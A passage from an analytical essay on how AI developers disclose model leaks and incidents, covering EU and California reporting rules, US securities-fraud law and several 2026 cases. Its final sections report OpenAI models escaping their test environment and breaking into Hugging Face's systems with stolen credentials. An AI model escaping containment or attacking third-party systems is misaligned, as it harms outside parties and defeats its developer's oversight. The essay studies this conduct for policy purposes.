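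An EU report would also be much more useful for attribution than a Californian one. The first report has to identify the model and describe the events that led to the incident, and a final report must follow within 60 days of the company resolving the problem. The AI Office would then have a written statement of whose weights had leaked and, as far as the company knew, how. The code makes this easier to admit by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code is less precise about what counts as a serious incident, and Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting one among the questions it leaves open.

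The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, enough to outweigh the gain from many lies. But these fines are for breaking the Act, and a company that has not signed the code may argue that it can comply in another way.

None of these rules would have required a report on miqu. Its base model, Llama 2, had 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about two trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Mistral's few weeks of retraining are unlikely to have added enough to reach either threshold.

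Numbat, the alleged Anthropic checkpoint, might well pass both thresholds if it were genuine. But Anthropic would not have to notify California unless somebody had been hurt, and any report to either California or the AI Office would be confidential. The lack of a public report is therefore not evidence that the files are fake.

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report the theft of a model even if it has harmed nobody, since reporting is meant to inform governments before people die. They also point out that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage. The main objection is that companies and officials would have to deal with many minor incidents, but thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough to make this a weak objection.

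### False denials and "no comment" in securities law

Investors can be a greater threat to a dishonest company than safety regulators. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as half-truths, which mislead by omission. An honest mistake is not fraud, because the speaker must have known that the statement was misleading or, in most courts, have been reckless about it.

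The Supreme Court considered a false denial in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976, and over the next two years it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 it agreed to a takeover at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the first denial sued.

The Court rejected Basic's argument that the talks were too uncertain to matter to investors until the two companies had agreed on a price and structure. It held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. By that reasoning, a 20% chance that a company has lost a model worth $5 billion could matter a great deal to investors, even while engineers are still checking the file.

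The Court added that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" is generally the "functional equivalent of silence". A company that does not want to discuss a leak can therefore usually decline to comment lawfully. Because that option is fairly safe, the company has less reason to risk a false denial.

*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) confirmed that silence protects firms from some investor lawsuits. A Macquarie subsidiary stored large quantities of a high-sulphur fuel oil, and a United Nations agency had adopted shipping rules that would reduce demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss this risk in its public reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were storing less oil, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that another securities regulation required Macquarie to disclose the risk. The Court ruled unanimously that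 even if the regulation did require this, investors could not sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. They had to identify a statement by Macquarie that the omission made misleading.

Three possible statements about a leak show where the boundary lies. Suppose a listed developer knows that someone has stolen its best model.

- "No comment" is generally safe, unless another rule requires disclosure.
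- "That file is not ours" is false, and may be fraud if the leak matters to investors.
- "We protect our weights with industry-leading security" may be a half-truth, though a court might dismiss it as too vague for investors to rely on.

Companies also tell half-truths in routine reports when they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, which had reported no material change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' private data (*In re Alphabet*). A developer that warns "hackers could steal our models" when it knows they already have would face a similar argument.

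Firms cannot always stay silent. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company going public must also file a registration statement, and investors can sue if it omits a material fact that the law required it to include. The *Macquarie* ruling does not protect companies from such suits, or from SEC action when they break its disclosure rules.

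These laws are much easier to apply to some AI developers than to others. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba all have shares listed in the United States. Although Alibaba is Chinese, its New York listing means that its American shareholders could sue over a false denial. Under *Basic*, shareholders in listed companies can also presume that a public lie affected the market price. They do not each have to prove that they read the denial, which makes large class actions possible.

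Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales of shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money from investors, who could sue over a false statement about stolen weights but would normally have to show that they relied on it when buying shares. The rule generally does not cover shares bought and sold abroad, so it is a weak constraint on Xiaomi, whose main listing is in Hong Kong, and on Huawei, which has no publicly traded shares. It does not constrain an anonymous uploader, who has no investors.

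### Anthropic "investigates" access to Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic gave an answer between silence and confirmation when it said it was "investigating" reported unauthorised access to its model Mythos. The report concerned people using the model without permission, not leaked weights. Someone who gets into an online service can question the model, and might collect enough answers to distil it, but cannot run it elsewhere without the weights.

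A company that says it is "investigating" a report commits itself to very little. Anthropic's use of the word shows that it knew of the report and did not dismiss it at once. Suppose a company would give this answer 80% of the time if the access had happened and 50% of the time if it had not, because it would sometimes reject a baseless report immediately. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6, which would raise a 50% probability that the access happened to about 62%.

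Saying that it was investigating was also legally cautious, because Anthropic avoided the risk of a false denial and could say more once it knew the facts. But if a company has already established that an intrusion took place and keeps telling investors that it is looking into a report, the statement starts to look like a half-truth. Outsiders should therefore trust such a statement less as the weeks pass.

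The reported access to Mythos is almost no evidence that the Numbat files were genuine, though someone who remembered only that outsiders had "got into Mythos" might think otherwise. Using a model does not give anyone a copy of its weights, and burner22 claimed that the files came from a later training run. SB 53 also distinguishes using a model from accessing its weights, because its reporting rule refers to unauthorised access to the weights.

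### OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI made a far more damaging admission on 21 July 2026, when it acknowledged that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. No weights had leaked, but the attribution problem was similar, because Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the intrusion happened on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming a culprit. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack* notes that Hugging Face could not tell which language model the attacker had used. Recognising the model would not have revealed who was running it, since any customer can use a commercial model.

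OpenAI apparently did not know either until the two companies spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials after an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. The match is strong evidence because each company had identified the credentials from its own records before the two spoke.

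OpenAI (2026) then named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Outsiders had never had access to the unreleased model, so they could not have identified it by comparing its behaviour with that of known models. The developer's statement supplied the attribution rather than supporting one that others had already made.

The admission was also clearly against OpenAI's interest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we had a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A company with no connection to the attack would have had almost no reason to accept the blame and the legal risk. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI was responsible, and that OpenAI would confirm responsibility with probability 0.7 if it was responsible and 0.0001 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 7,000, so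 the confirmation raises the probability that OpenAI was responsible to about 99.7%.

As with Harris's confession in *Williamson*, the damaging part of OpenAI's account does not make the rest credible. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and stressed how capable its models were, which might appeal to some customers. A week later it added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved. Outsiders could not check this by examining the unreleased model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

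The July statement also left out how long OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble. In an August technical report, the company said it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the test continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI may not have understood in July how the earlier events were connected. Even so, its first statement was much better evidence of whose models were responsible than of how well the company had supervised them.

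OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the researchers could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. Their work could therefore support OpenAI's account of what its models did, but could not establish what the company knew beforehand.

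No disclosure law seems to have forced OpenAI to speak. A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met every condition of the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer. But silence would have been dangerous, because Hugging Face was still investigating and now had records that pointed to OpenAI. Exposure was so likely that even a large gain would not have justified the risk of lying. The confirmation is very good evidence about the attack, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would be as open about something only its own staff could discover.

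The admission led California's attorney general to announce an investigation and members of Congress to demand records. Other developers may conclude that it is better to say nothing when they can, which is the disadvantage of voluntary disclosure that Arnold and Llerena describe.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require monitoring for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The monitoring requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the victim would be the developer rather than a third party.

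California may still change its rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In early December he was planning another order to help agencies put new AI regulations into effect faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Unless those rules drop the requirement of death or injury, a developer that loses its weights will usually be able to keep the loss from both the state and the public.
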